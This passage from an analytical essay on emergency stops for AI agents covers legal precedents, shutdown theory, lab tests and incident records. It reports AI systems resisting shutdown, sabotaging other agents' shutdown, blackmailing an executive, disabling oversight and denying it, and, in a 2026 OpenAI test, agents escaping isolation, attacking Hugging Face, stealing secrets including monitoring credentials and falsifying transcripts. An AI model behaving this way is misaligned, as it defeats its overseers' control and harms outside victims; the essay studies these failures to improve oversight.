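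The FBI asked a federal court in Texas for permission to delete the web shells itself. In its application, which the government later released with the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), the FBI argued that most of the remaining owners were unlikely to act because the web shells were hard to find or the owners lacked the technical skill. In the terms of Deeks's test, these owners were unable to deal with the threat themselves. The FBI had the passwords to the web shells, so it could send each one a command to delete itself.

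The warrant has most of the provisions that a conditional power should have. It listed the scripts, gave the FBI 14 days to act, and required agents to leave everything else on the servers alone. The FBI had tested the command on its own server and briefed an outside expert. But the owners had no chance to object beforehand, because the FBI could delay telling them for up to 30 days in case the hackers learned of the plan and altered the scripts.

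According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* (2021), the FBI had not repaired the flaws or searched for other malicious software, so an owner who did nothing remained open to another break-in. The government has since sought warrants under the same rule for other equipment, including infected routers in homes and small offices (FBI, *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*).

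Neither case is a complete precedent for AI agents. Hardly anybody wanted Coreflood or a hacker's web shell on their computer, so stopping them took away nothing the owners valued, and the main risk was accidental damage. A deployer usually installs its agent on purpose and may depend on it. A court considering an order to stop the agent would have to weigh losses that barely arose in 2011 or 2021, and might face a deployer who wanted to keep it running.

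### CrowdStrike, July 2024

Both operations used central commands carefully and on a limited scale. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a routine command containing an error to all its customers at once.

CrowdStrike's software, called a sensor, runs on customers' computers and monitors them for attacks. It operates in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can observe almost everything and attackers have trouble disabling it. A fault there can crash the computer. CrowdStrike sent out ten to twelve small files of new detection rules every day.

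CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files got through. The file type allowed for 21 values, but the sensor supplied only 20. In earlier tests and releases, the rule for the 21st was a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never had to read that value. On 19 July, a new file contained a specific rule for it. The program that checked new files approved this one because it was written as if the sensor would supply all 21 values. The sensors then tried to read the missing value, and Windows crashed.

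CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 Universal Time and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated that the file affected about 8.5 million computers, an average of about 109,000 for each minute it was available (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update*, 2024). That was under 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, banks and emergency services. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled more than 5,500 flights.

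Withdrawing the file prevented further crashes but did not fix the computers that had already crashed. Some recovered after several restarts. For others, Microsoft released a repair tool. It ran from a USB drive, as CISA's *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024) notes, so somebody had to go to each machine. About 99% of the sensors were back online ten days later. A faulty stop command for AI agents would probably be easier to reverse if it only paused them, and much harder if it damaged the harness or the machine it runs on.

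The House Homeland Security Committee's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024) quotes a company executive as saying that the file went to all customers "in one session". CrowdStrike now releases such files to a small group first, watches the results and then widens the release in stages. An emergency stop can't always wait for a staged release. In the payments company's incident, where harm doubled every 20 minutes, a ten-minute trial would let the harm grow by 41%. The developer should test the stop beforehand by using the real command on a few willing customers at a quiet hour.

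The committee also heard that the outage had hit federal agencies, including CISA, which helps others respond to such incidents. A regulator whose staff rely on the same AI model as the firms they supervise could lose its own tools when it orders a stop. An attacker could also misuse such a channel deliberately. The GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, compared CrowdStrike's failure to the earlier SolarWinds attack, in which intruders got into organisations through trusted network management software.

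Customers had little chance to refuse the file. CrowdStrike let them stay one or two versions behind on the sensor, but it sent the daily rule files separately and didn't let customers choose when and where to install them until after the outage. Delta says it had declined automatic updates. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that in May 2025 a Georgia judge let the airline pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass.

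### When subordinates cannot refuse or fear punishment

Orders inside a human institution pass through people who can refuse them. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next official in line carried out the order, but the resignations had made it a public scandal, and within two weeks the administration appointed another special prosecutor.

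Institutions have some protection against bad orders because carrying them out takes many people. Suppose a bad order requires the help of fifty officials, each with an independent 5% chance of openly refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If fifty copies of one model do the work instead, and their shared training makes them all respond alike, the chance stays at 5%. A deployer that replaces its staff with agents also loses the employees who might have reported it to a regulator.

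Fear of punishment influences people before they act. A banker may turn down a fraudulent loan because he could lose his savings, his profession or his freedom, and a bank's employees cooperate with the FDIC partly because obstruction is a crime. A model has none of these things to lose. Its developer can train it to make a kind of output less likely, but this changes the model rather than deterring it. The threat of punishment therefore has to fall on the people who build and run the system, which is why Vermeer's point about liability matters.

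Developers already train commercial models to refuse many requests for help with weapons or fraud. In some ways, trained refusal is better than human refusal, because a model doesn't tire and nobody can bribe it or threaten its family. But trained refusal mainly protects against the deployer and its users. Whoever controls the training can remove it, including a developer acting under government pressure, and so can anyone with the skill to retrain an open-weight model. Nixon could replace Richardson, but he had no comparable way to remove Richardson's willingness to refuse.

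A model trained to refuse harmful orders may also refuse the override. For example, a model that sorts a hospital's emergency patients could treat an order to halt as harmful. A developer can try to train the model so that it may decline a task but never interferes with being stopped. The final cut-off should still be outside the model, in the account, the credentials or the server, so that it works whatever the model outputs.

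The harness could halt the model in an orderly way, like a machine's category 1 stop, by giving it five minutes to finish its work and then cutting it off even if it hasn't finished.

Nobody inside the software can object to a mistaken stop order the way Yoshida did at Fukushima. The objection would have to come from people elsewhere in the chain, such as the deployer's staff or the engineer at the developer who carries out the order. Automating the engineer's part saves a few minutes but removes the last person who could ask what will happen to the patients.

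## Whether AI systems accept being stopped: formal results and controlled tests

An agent that stopped whenever an authorised person asked would make central override much easier, because it could first finish or cancel its work in an orderly way. Researchers have proved theorems about idealised agents and tested real models to find out whether AI systems will stop when asked. They call it "resistance" when a system keeps itself running despite an order to stop, or prevents someone from giving one, whether or not the system feels fear or wants to live.

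### The off-switch game

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a game between a machine and a human who can switch it off. The machine aims to serve the human's preferences but is unsure what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait so the human can veto it.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits for a human who never errs, the human allows only good actions, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The machine therefore does better by letting the human decide whether to switch it off, even though nobody has ordered it to obey.

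Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

Waiting is worth more than 4 only while e, the human's error rate, is below one third. This limit falls as the machine becomes more confident, and a machine that is certain gains nothing from a veto. If the action is good with probability 0.95, acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so the machine should defer only to a human who errs less than about 10% of the time.

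This is a problem for central override, because a developer will usually misjudge purchase requests more often than the joinery firm's owner would. An agent built on this principle might defer to the owner and ignore the developer, even when she has no working way to stop it.

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, adds that people may correctly judge that a system should stop but keep it running because it is useful. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) showed that agents that would each defer to a human when alone may not do so in a group, once each takes account of the others.

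### Learning from interruptions

Machines that learn by trial and error can learn unintended behavior from being stopped. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for each trip to fetch boxes from the yard and 6 for staying inside to sort them. Its supervisor halts half the trips because of rain, and a halted trip earns nothing. Trips now average 5 points, so the robot learns to stay indoors. A robot that could reach its own off switch might learn to disable it.

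Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (2016) called a learner "safely interruptible" if interruptions don't distort what it eventually learns to do. They proved that some common algorithms already have this property and that others can be modified to have it. An algorithm that values each step by the best that could follow it is unaffected by interruptions, but one that values each step by what actually followed learns to avoid them.

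The result mainly concerns training, because stopping a deployed model normally leaves its weights unchanged. A developer that later trained the model on records of interrupted jobs would need to be more careful.

### Why a useful agent might protect its switch

Elliott Thornley (2025) considered an agent that understands its shutdown button and can influence whether anyone presses it. The agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead and cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thornley proved that such an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward. It will leave the button alone only if it has no preference between the two.

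Useful agents usually have a preference between being on and being off. Perez points out a trade-off in Thornley's theorems. Noticing small differences between outcomes and being patient about distant rewards make an agent more useful, but can also strengthen its incentive to interfere with shutdown. For example, a purchasing agent that values every future order will rarely rate being off exactly as good as being on. If it gives more weight to next month's orders, it will sacrifice more today to stay on and place them.

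In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that nobody has asked Thornley's agent to stop. He gives the example of a dog that would rather eat what it finds in the street, but may still prefer to drop it once its owner says so. A request to stop is evidence that continuing would go badly, and an agent that cares about human preferences would also count disobedience as bad in itself.

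This reply works only for agents that care about human preferences, which the off-switch game also assumes. Thorstad is also asking whether the theorems support fears of an existential catastrophe, but escalation has to deal with much smaller failures. An agent could care enough about people to avoid causing such a catastrophe and still finish a batch of invoices after someone told it to stop.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) reached a conclusion similar to Thornley's by assuming that a system is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. Under that assumption, for each goal that favours stopping in a new situation, there is an equally likely goal that leads a sufficiently patient system to avoid stopping. Thorstad rejects the assumption because models apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. In his example, a model that has learned not to steal garden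 snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

Penalizing an AI agent for ignoring a stop command does not reliably make it stop. If a designer deducts 1,000 points for ignoring the command, the agent will ignore it for a task worth 1,001. Alessio Benavoli and colleagues, whose proof Perez cites, showed that no finite penalty is large enough for every task, so the stop command has to rank above all other goals, however many points they are worth. Even this works only if the surrounding infrastructure can handle the agent stopping.

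Another remedy, which builds on Thornley's work, is to train agents to be neutral about how long they run. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) did this in small grid games where agents collect coins and can make the game last longer. For any given length, the agents collected nearly as many coins as possible, but showed little preference between lengths. Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities. If a short game offered one coin and a long one ten, an ordinary agent would collect ten and a neutral agent would average 5.5. The loss might be acceptable for a purchasing agent, whose owner can decide how long it runs.

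### Making shutdown the goal

Conitzer proposes making shutdown the system's main goal and useful work its second. The system would run inside two nested enclosures, with an off switch between them. The inner enclosure would be deliberately weak, so that any nearly dangerous ability would let the system escape, for instance by solving puzzles that require a sophisticated understanding of other minds. A dangerously capable system would then reach the switch and turn itself off, while a less capable one would remain inside and do the useful work.

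Conitzer lists many ways this could go wrong. The system might do damage on its way to the switch, or create other systems to make sure it stays off. People might come to depend on it before it works out how to shut down. His informal proof assumes that every dangerous ability lets the system open the inner enclosure in time, that developers test systems of intermediate ability before building stronger ones, that the system goes straight to the switch, and that developers then stop building stronger systems.

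The last assumption is especially doubtful, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off has an obvious reason to strengthen the enclosure and try again. The valve also responds to ability rather than misbehaviour, so a modestly capable purchasing agent that ordered four thousand hinges because of a typing error would never set it off.

### Tests of a model's own shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* in September 2025 and revised it in January 2026. They ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, each of which had to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a warning that requesting the next problem would trigger its shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to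 answer later problems.

With no instruction about how to treat the shutdown, the three most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs, according to Thorstad. When the user's message also asked them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for OpenAI's o3 and 0% for its GPT-5, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. Thorstad and News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* give these rates for Grok 4 under different instructions:

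| Instruction to Grok 4 | Runs with resistance |
|---|---|
| None about allowing shutdown | 92.6% |
| The user's message asks it to allow shutdown | 72% |
| The message adds that this applies even if it interferes with the task | 67% |
| The message says that shutdown outranks every other instruction | 2% |
| The request to allow shutdown is in the system prompt | 97% |

Perez reports that moving the request to the system prompt made most models, not just Grok 4, more likely to resist. The system prompt is the natural place for a deployer's rule about stopping, because its instructions normally outrank a user's message.

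BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes an independent repetition that used another model, o4-mini, and put the request in the system prompt. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of 1,000 runs in the original. The sample is small enough that chance could explain the difference.

A 2025 re-test at Google DeepMind is stronger evidence against the idea that the models were protecting themselves. Rajamanoharan and Nanda strengthened the shutdown request and told three leading models exactly how to comply, and the models stopped resisting. They also didn't resist when told that they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. Models trying to preserve themselves should have resisted more. A better explanation for the earlier resistance is that the models had a task to finish and no clear indication of which instruction took priority.

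Thorstad adds that the test involved a single kind of task and no serious harm, and that after models were asked to comply, most of the trouble came from one of the thirteen. All this weakens the case that models have a general drive to survive. It is less reassuring to someone trying to stop an agent, because an agent that misunderstands a stop order can do as much damage as one that defies it. During an incident, the order is likely to arrive in the middle of a task and in untested wording.

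### Tests with several agents

In April 2026, Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* described research at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which models acted to prevent other models from being shut down. Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller and colleagues then studied such interference across 17 models in *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, published on 23 September 2026. Financial Express reported that agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs.

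The agents had no job to complete before the shutdown and only had to explore their surroundings, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), a German trade report. An unfinished task therefore cannot explain why they interfered with it. They interfered more when the shutdown was harder to reverse and when more agents took part. An explicit ban reduced the interference but did not eliminate it. The rate was also lower when the agent facing shutdown was unfamiliar, and much lower when the setting presented shutdown as routine.

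Giving the agents an unrelated task almost ended the interference. The joinery firm's purchasing agent, like most deployed agents, has a job to do, so its situation is closer to this condition than to the one that produced the headline figure. But interference rose again when the task triggered the shutdown. A developer that responded to an escalation by using an AI agent to stop other agents would be giving it that kind of task.

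The effect of routine suggests that a deployer could take the simple precaution of pausing its agents regularly and describing the pauses to them as ordinary maintenance. The pauses would also show whether the switch works. However, the researchers varied how they presented a shutdown in the test setting and did not test whether a history of real pauses has the same effect.

### From the laboratory to deployed agents

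These percentages don't measure how likely a deployed agent is to resist a stop. Perez notes that the test scenarios are stylised, that models often suspect a test, and that nobody has measured how often resistance occurs in ordinary use. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might play along with an obviously staged scenario.

The amount of pressure in the scenario also seems to matter. In an Anthropic study that Perez describes, leading models in a simulated company blackmailed an executive in 79% to 96% of runs when they faced decommissioning. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%, compared with 26% for avoiding effort. The two studies used different models and scoring, so the difference between their results can't be attributed to pressure alone.

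Even if a model complied in all 300 runs of a test, its true rate of resistance could plausibly be as high as 1%. At that rate, a developer that sent 10,000 stop requests a year would face about 100 failures. Some would probably occur in unusual situations the test left out, which could include emergencies.

### Stopping a system without its help

When a higher level asks an agent to stop, the model receives the request as text alongside its other instructions. Perez concludes that a model treats even a firm command as one more consideration to weigh. The deployer usually writes many of the agent's instructions, and an unwilling deployer could tell the agent to ignore requests from the developer. A stop that relied on the agent's cooperation would then fail against the deployer it was meant to override.

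Better training would not remove this weakness, and an agent trained to obey every stop request would also obey impostors, so the final cut-off has to stay outside the model.

Asking the agent to stop is still worthwhile when there is time, because an orderly stop costs the joinery firm $100 and an abrupt one costs $2,000. If the agent complies 98% of the time and the developer cuts it off after five minutes when it doesn't, the average cost is $138. Asking first is then worthwhile if the five-minute wait adds less than about $1,860 of harm. If the agent complies only 28% of the time, as Grok 4 did after a plain request, that limit falls to about $530.

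At the payments company, where harm doubles every 20 minutes, waiting another five minutes after the first half hour would add about $5,400 in harm. That is more than the $5,000 cost of a needless stop, so the developer should cut the agent off without asking.

Outside controls often have to be automatic as well. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor detected nearly 95% of agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. For an agent that takes 30 actions a minute, that is about seven seconds' warning, enough for a program to hold a payment but not for anyone to make a phone call.

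The higher level also needs to confirm independently that the stop worked. Perez cites experiments in which models disabled their oversight and then denied it. In one study, they kept up the deception in more than 85% of follow-up questions. After stopping the joinery firm's agent, the developer should ask the suppliers, rather than the agent, whether the orders have stopped.

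## What happened when AI systems caused harm: incident records and the cases of 2026

Laboratory tests show how a model responds to an order to stop, but not how often anyone gives that order while a system is causing harm in the world, or how long it takes them to do so. Perez looked for an answer in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, modelled on registries of air accidents and dangerous products. Each entry must involve an alleged harm or near miss that would not have happened without an AI system.

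### How Perez coded the incidents

In May 2026 the database held 1,480 incidents, the earliest from 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop his definitions and coded the other 1,400. He asked whether the AI system was central or incidental to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Where a stop was feasible but nobody had provided for one, he also asked whether the technology or the legal power to stop the system was missing.

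Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, first coded each incident from the database's summary and up to eight reports, without seeing each other's answers. Where they disagreed, Perez either decided the case himself or applied rules he had registered in advance. He registered these rules before resolving the full set, but after looking at the disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents. The last rule settled any remaining dispute against his own thesis, for example by counting a doubtful stop as a stop.

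The models' answers matched for 91% of incidents on whether the AI was central, 80% on what stopped it and 60% on whether a stop was feasible. The 80% overstates the coders' reliability because most incidents involved no stop, so two coders who usually answered "no stop" would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the coders achieved. Kappa for what stopped the system was 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 63% of the time. Actual agreement was 17 percentage points higher, out of a possible 37. On feasibility, kappa was only 0.32.

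Perez notes that kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category. But in the last trial of his definitions, on a fresh sample, kappa for coding what stopped the system was 0.77, so the full set was harder to code than the trial suggested.

### Who did the stopping

Perez excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, which left 1,213. In 972 of them, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 divide as follows:

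| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from an agency or another executive authority | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

The built-in cut-off, which is what people usually mean by "kill switch", came last. Private companies could act quickly. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, after it began producing racist and antisemitic posts. Among the public authorities, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, a stop that Perez considers the most consequential in the database. It acted on preliminary evidence, but only after flight-control software had contributed to two fatal crashes.

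Courts tended to act late. For example, one of the 41 court orders set aside a debt that the Australian government's automated "robodebt" system had raised, but by then the government had already stopped raising debts that way.

Agencies, courts and infrastructure companies account for 133 stops, or 11% of all the incidents. This is the closest the data come to a count of central overrides, but it is rough. Perez's results do not show whether anyone first asked the operator to act, whether the operator had tried and failed, or how long it took before the stop.

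The definition of a stop also matters a great deal. Under the coding rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop. In 2016 a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and resumed its patrol, and the mall docked its robots within days. Perez classifies this case as no stop. In 2018 Uber suspended its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, which he classifies as a stop. The two cases look similar enough that another coder might reasonably have given them the same label.

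### What was missing when nobody stopped the system

Perez found that in 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone had a means of stopping the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, no such means existed, though one was possible. He judged that 506 of these lacked a legal or institutional power to stop the system and 126 lacked a technology to do so. He found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle.

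COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, illustrates the legal gap. Critics documented that its predictions were inaccurate and racially skewed, and defendants challenged it in court. It would have been technically easy to switch off, but the courts that heard the challenges let its use continue, and nobody else was responsible for reviewing or withdrawing it.

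What was missing depended heavily on the kind of harm:

| Kind of harm | Legal power missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

The balance between missing legal powers and missing technology also shifts as systems act more independently. Perez counts a system as agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision. For these systems, a legal power was missing in 5 cases and a technology was missing in 30.

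Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents, so they are weak evidence that someone trying to stop an AI agent mostly needs better switches. With a car, the missing technology may be a system that recognises a hazard in time. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The joinery firm's owner could see the hazard but lacked a password. Six incidents are too few to say which problem is more common among agents like hers.

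The large legal share is also open to question because Perez's rules automatically classify harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. He reasons that victims mainly lack a right to have the content removed and a way to enforce that right across borders. He acknowledges that reliably screening such content in advance isn't technically feasible, and that a reader who gives this more weight would call many of the cases technical.

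His own check covers the 78 cases in which a rule settled a disagreement between the two models. Counting them all as technical lowers the legal share from 80% to 68%. But the models had also applied the content rule while coding, and both cited it in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 counted as technical, the legal share would fall to 41% (257 of 632). The claim that law is usually what is missing therefore depends largely on how deepfakes are classified, and deepfakes have little to do with a deployer losing control of an agent.

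An unused stop is also hard to distinguish from an absent one. If an operator could switch off its own system but nobody could make it do so, one coder might say that a stop was available, and another that the power to require it was missing. The two models disagreed in this way on 273 of the 972 incidents. Better numbers would be most useful here, because this is the case in which a higher level must decide whether to step in when a deployer is unwilling to act.

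### What the database can and cannot show

People report AI systems that cause visible harm but seldom report ones that somebody switched off in time. Suppose that 1,000 systems malfunction in a year and their deployers promptly stop 800 of them. If the press covers 50 of those cases and all 200 of the others, a database will contain 250 incidents and show a stop in 20% of them, although the true rate was 80%. These figures are invented, but they show that Perez could have found the same result even if deployers usually stopped malfunctioning systems promptly. Perez points out that the database also accepts near misses, which reduces the bias, but it does not label them and nobody knows how many it contains.

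Machine coding adds another uncertainty, because two models can make the same mistake. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen from the harder and more serious ones, and changed the answer in five. That rate would presumably be lower across the whole set. The main result, that about four in five incidents in the database had no stop, is more reliable. The figure was 83% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout, and deciding the disputed cases the other way raises the overall figure from 80% to about 86%.

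Stops were more common with more autonomous systems, occurring in 18% of incidents for ordinary tools, 23% for systems that assist a human decision, and 32% for agentic ones. Perez does not settle on a reason. One possibility is that regulators can suspend a driverless car's permit to use the road, whereas a purchasing agent needs no permit.

Only two of the 1,213 incidents involve an AI system resisting being stopped, a behavior much studied in laboratories. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it in San Francisco. In 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. The database snapshot, however, ended in May 2026, two months before the largest known incident involving AI agents.

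### Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well two models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. They ran as agents in an environment that was supposed to be closed, without some of the safeguards in customers' versions, so that the test would show their full capabilities. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so it had no customer to consult before stopping anything.

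OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that gives most of the dates. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) supplies the victim's side.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
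| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI discovers that agents have taken over an internal server, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has contained an attack by an unknown AI system |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
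| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the link publicly |
| 25 July | OpenAI halts all training and use of the research model |

**The alert of 27 June.** Chin and colleagues describe a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. OpenAI managed the first step that day, when its responders traced the alert to the test and saw that agents were using an internal server both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. It failed at the deciding step, when the on-call staff advised letting the test continue.

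A pause would have done little harm, since it would have delayed some researchers and cut off no customers. If a needless pause cost $50,000 and a timely one avoided $10 million of damage (both figures are invented), pausing was worthwhile if the chance of preventing that damage was above about 0.5%. The agents had already left their assigned task and started using the network for their own purposes, so the chance was surely higher than that. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and it has begun to rewrite its rules on who must be told and who decides.

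**The restart of 7 July.** The first real interruption was accidental and came late on 4 July, when the agents generated so much traffic that the server failed. Staff restoring it found that agents had gained administrator powers over it. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, had a rebuilt server running within hours and closed the weaknesses it had found. It reported the flaw to the software's maker the next day.

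The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on the 8th. OpenAI had fixed the known holes, but the agents still had the same tasks, including some that were impossible to complete honestly, and the same reason to look for new holes.

According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know that the message board existed or why it mattered. But one team had seen agents using it in May, and the responders had seen it on 27 June. For weeks, this information did not reach the people who could have required the board's removal before restarting.

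**What the victim could do.** Like the hardware supplier's clerk, Hugging Face could clearly see the harm but did not know who was causing it. Unlike the clerk, it could remove the intruder. It closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also went to the police. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint after a business partner turned out to be responsible.

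The exact time of detection is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. The intrusion ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

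Hugging Face then had to work out what thousands of automated actions had done. It gave the attack logs to leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It advises others to choose and check such a model before an incident. A regulator that expects to investigate runaway agents would also need such a model.

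OpenAI's first statement credits Hugging Face with stopping the activity on its own systems. That is probably right, but it also helped that many of the agents' runs ended abruptly early on 12 July, after which the attack wound down. Outside investigators found these abrupt endings but could not establish what caused them.

On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI that used a different research model found keys that the earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain an administrator's powers. Stopping an agent does not delete its files, and another agent can use them to continue its work. A developer that suspends the joinery firm's agent should therefore check what that agent has saved before letting any agent use the same server.

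The alert that finally led to action came at 12:03 Universal Time on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from a store of passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that the agents disabled the tool, but a slower response would have given them more time to try.

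**How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible.** On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and they alerted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them, and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

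OpenAI's warning came before the attribution and helped to produce it, so waiting for certainty would have delayed the attribution. This is a good reason to require early notice to possible victims even when the evidence is weak, since a warning takes little effort and the recipient may have the missing evidence.

By then, nine days had passed since the first break-in. Other victims may have waited longer. In a 28 July update to its public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that agents in the same incident had used four accounts on four other services, and a few more in other tests. It was still reviewing the activity and promised to keep notifying the services' owners.

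**How long the stop took.** Blocking the test took about a day from the alert of 19 July, but shutting down every version of the research model took ten days. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that all work involving its family of models had stopped. The company halted all training and use of the model itself on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down one more version that it had overlooked. OpenAI had to find every version running on its own machines, whereas a developer may be able to withdraw a public service with one change. Customers kept their access to GPT-5.6 Sol throughout, which was easy to arrange because they used separate systems from the tests.

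### How far outsiders have checked OpenAI's account

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and took part anyway.

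They also found that the agents had tampered with the evidence. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record by making it appear that they had run a different command. The falsification was all small in scale, but it weakens the assumption that software keeps better records than people do. Anyone who may later have to justify stopping an agent needs a copy of the log stored where the agent can't reach it.

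The investigation covers little of what matters most for escalation. It dealt mainly with 7 to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's own investigation and improvement plans. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI's own statements are therefore the main evidence for the advice of 27 June, the restart and the hours after the alert of 19 July.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge other limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had to rely on "often-unreliable" AI agents for much of the reading. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

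OpenAI's account has also changed as more information came out. Its first statement, on 21 July, described agents trying to steal the answers to a test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. The first statement also did not mention the alert of 27 June, which appeared in the technical report five weeks later. OpenAI may not have been hiding the alert, since the investigation had barely begun. But anyone deciding in July whether OpenAI could contain its agents would not have known about the alert, which was the most relevant fact.

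The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks future investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff. The interviews would probably be the most useful for questions of escalation, because transcripts of the agents' work can't show why a person on call decided to let a test continue.

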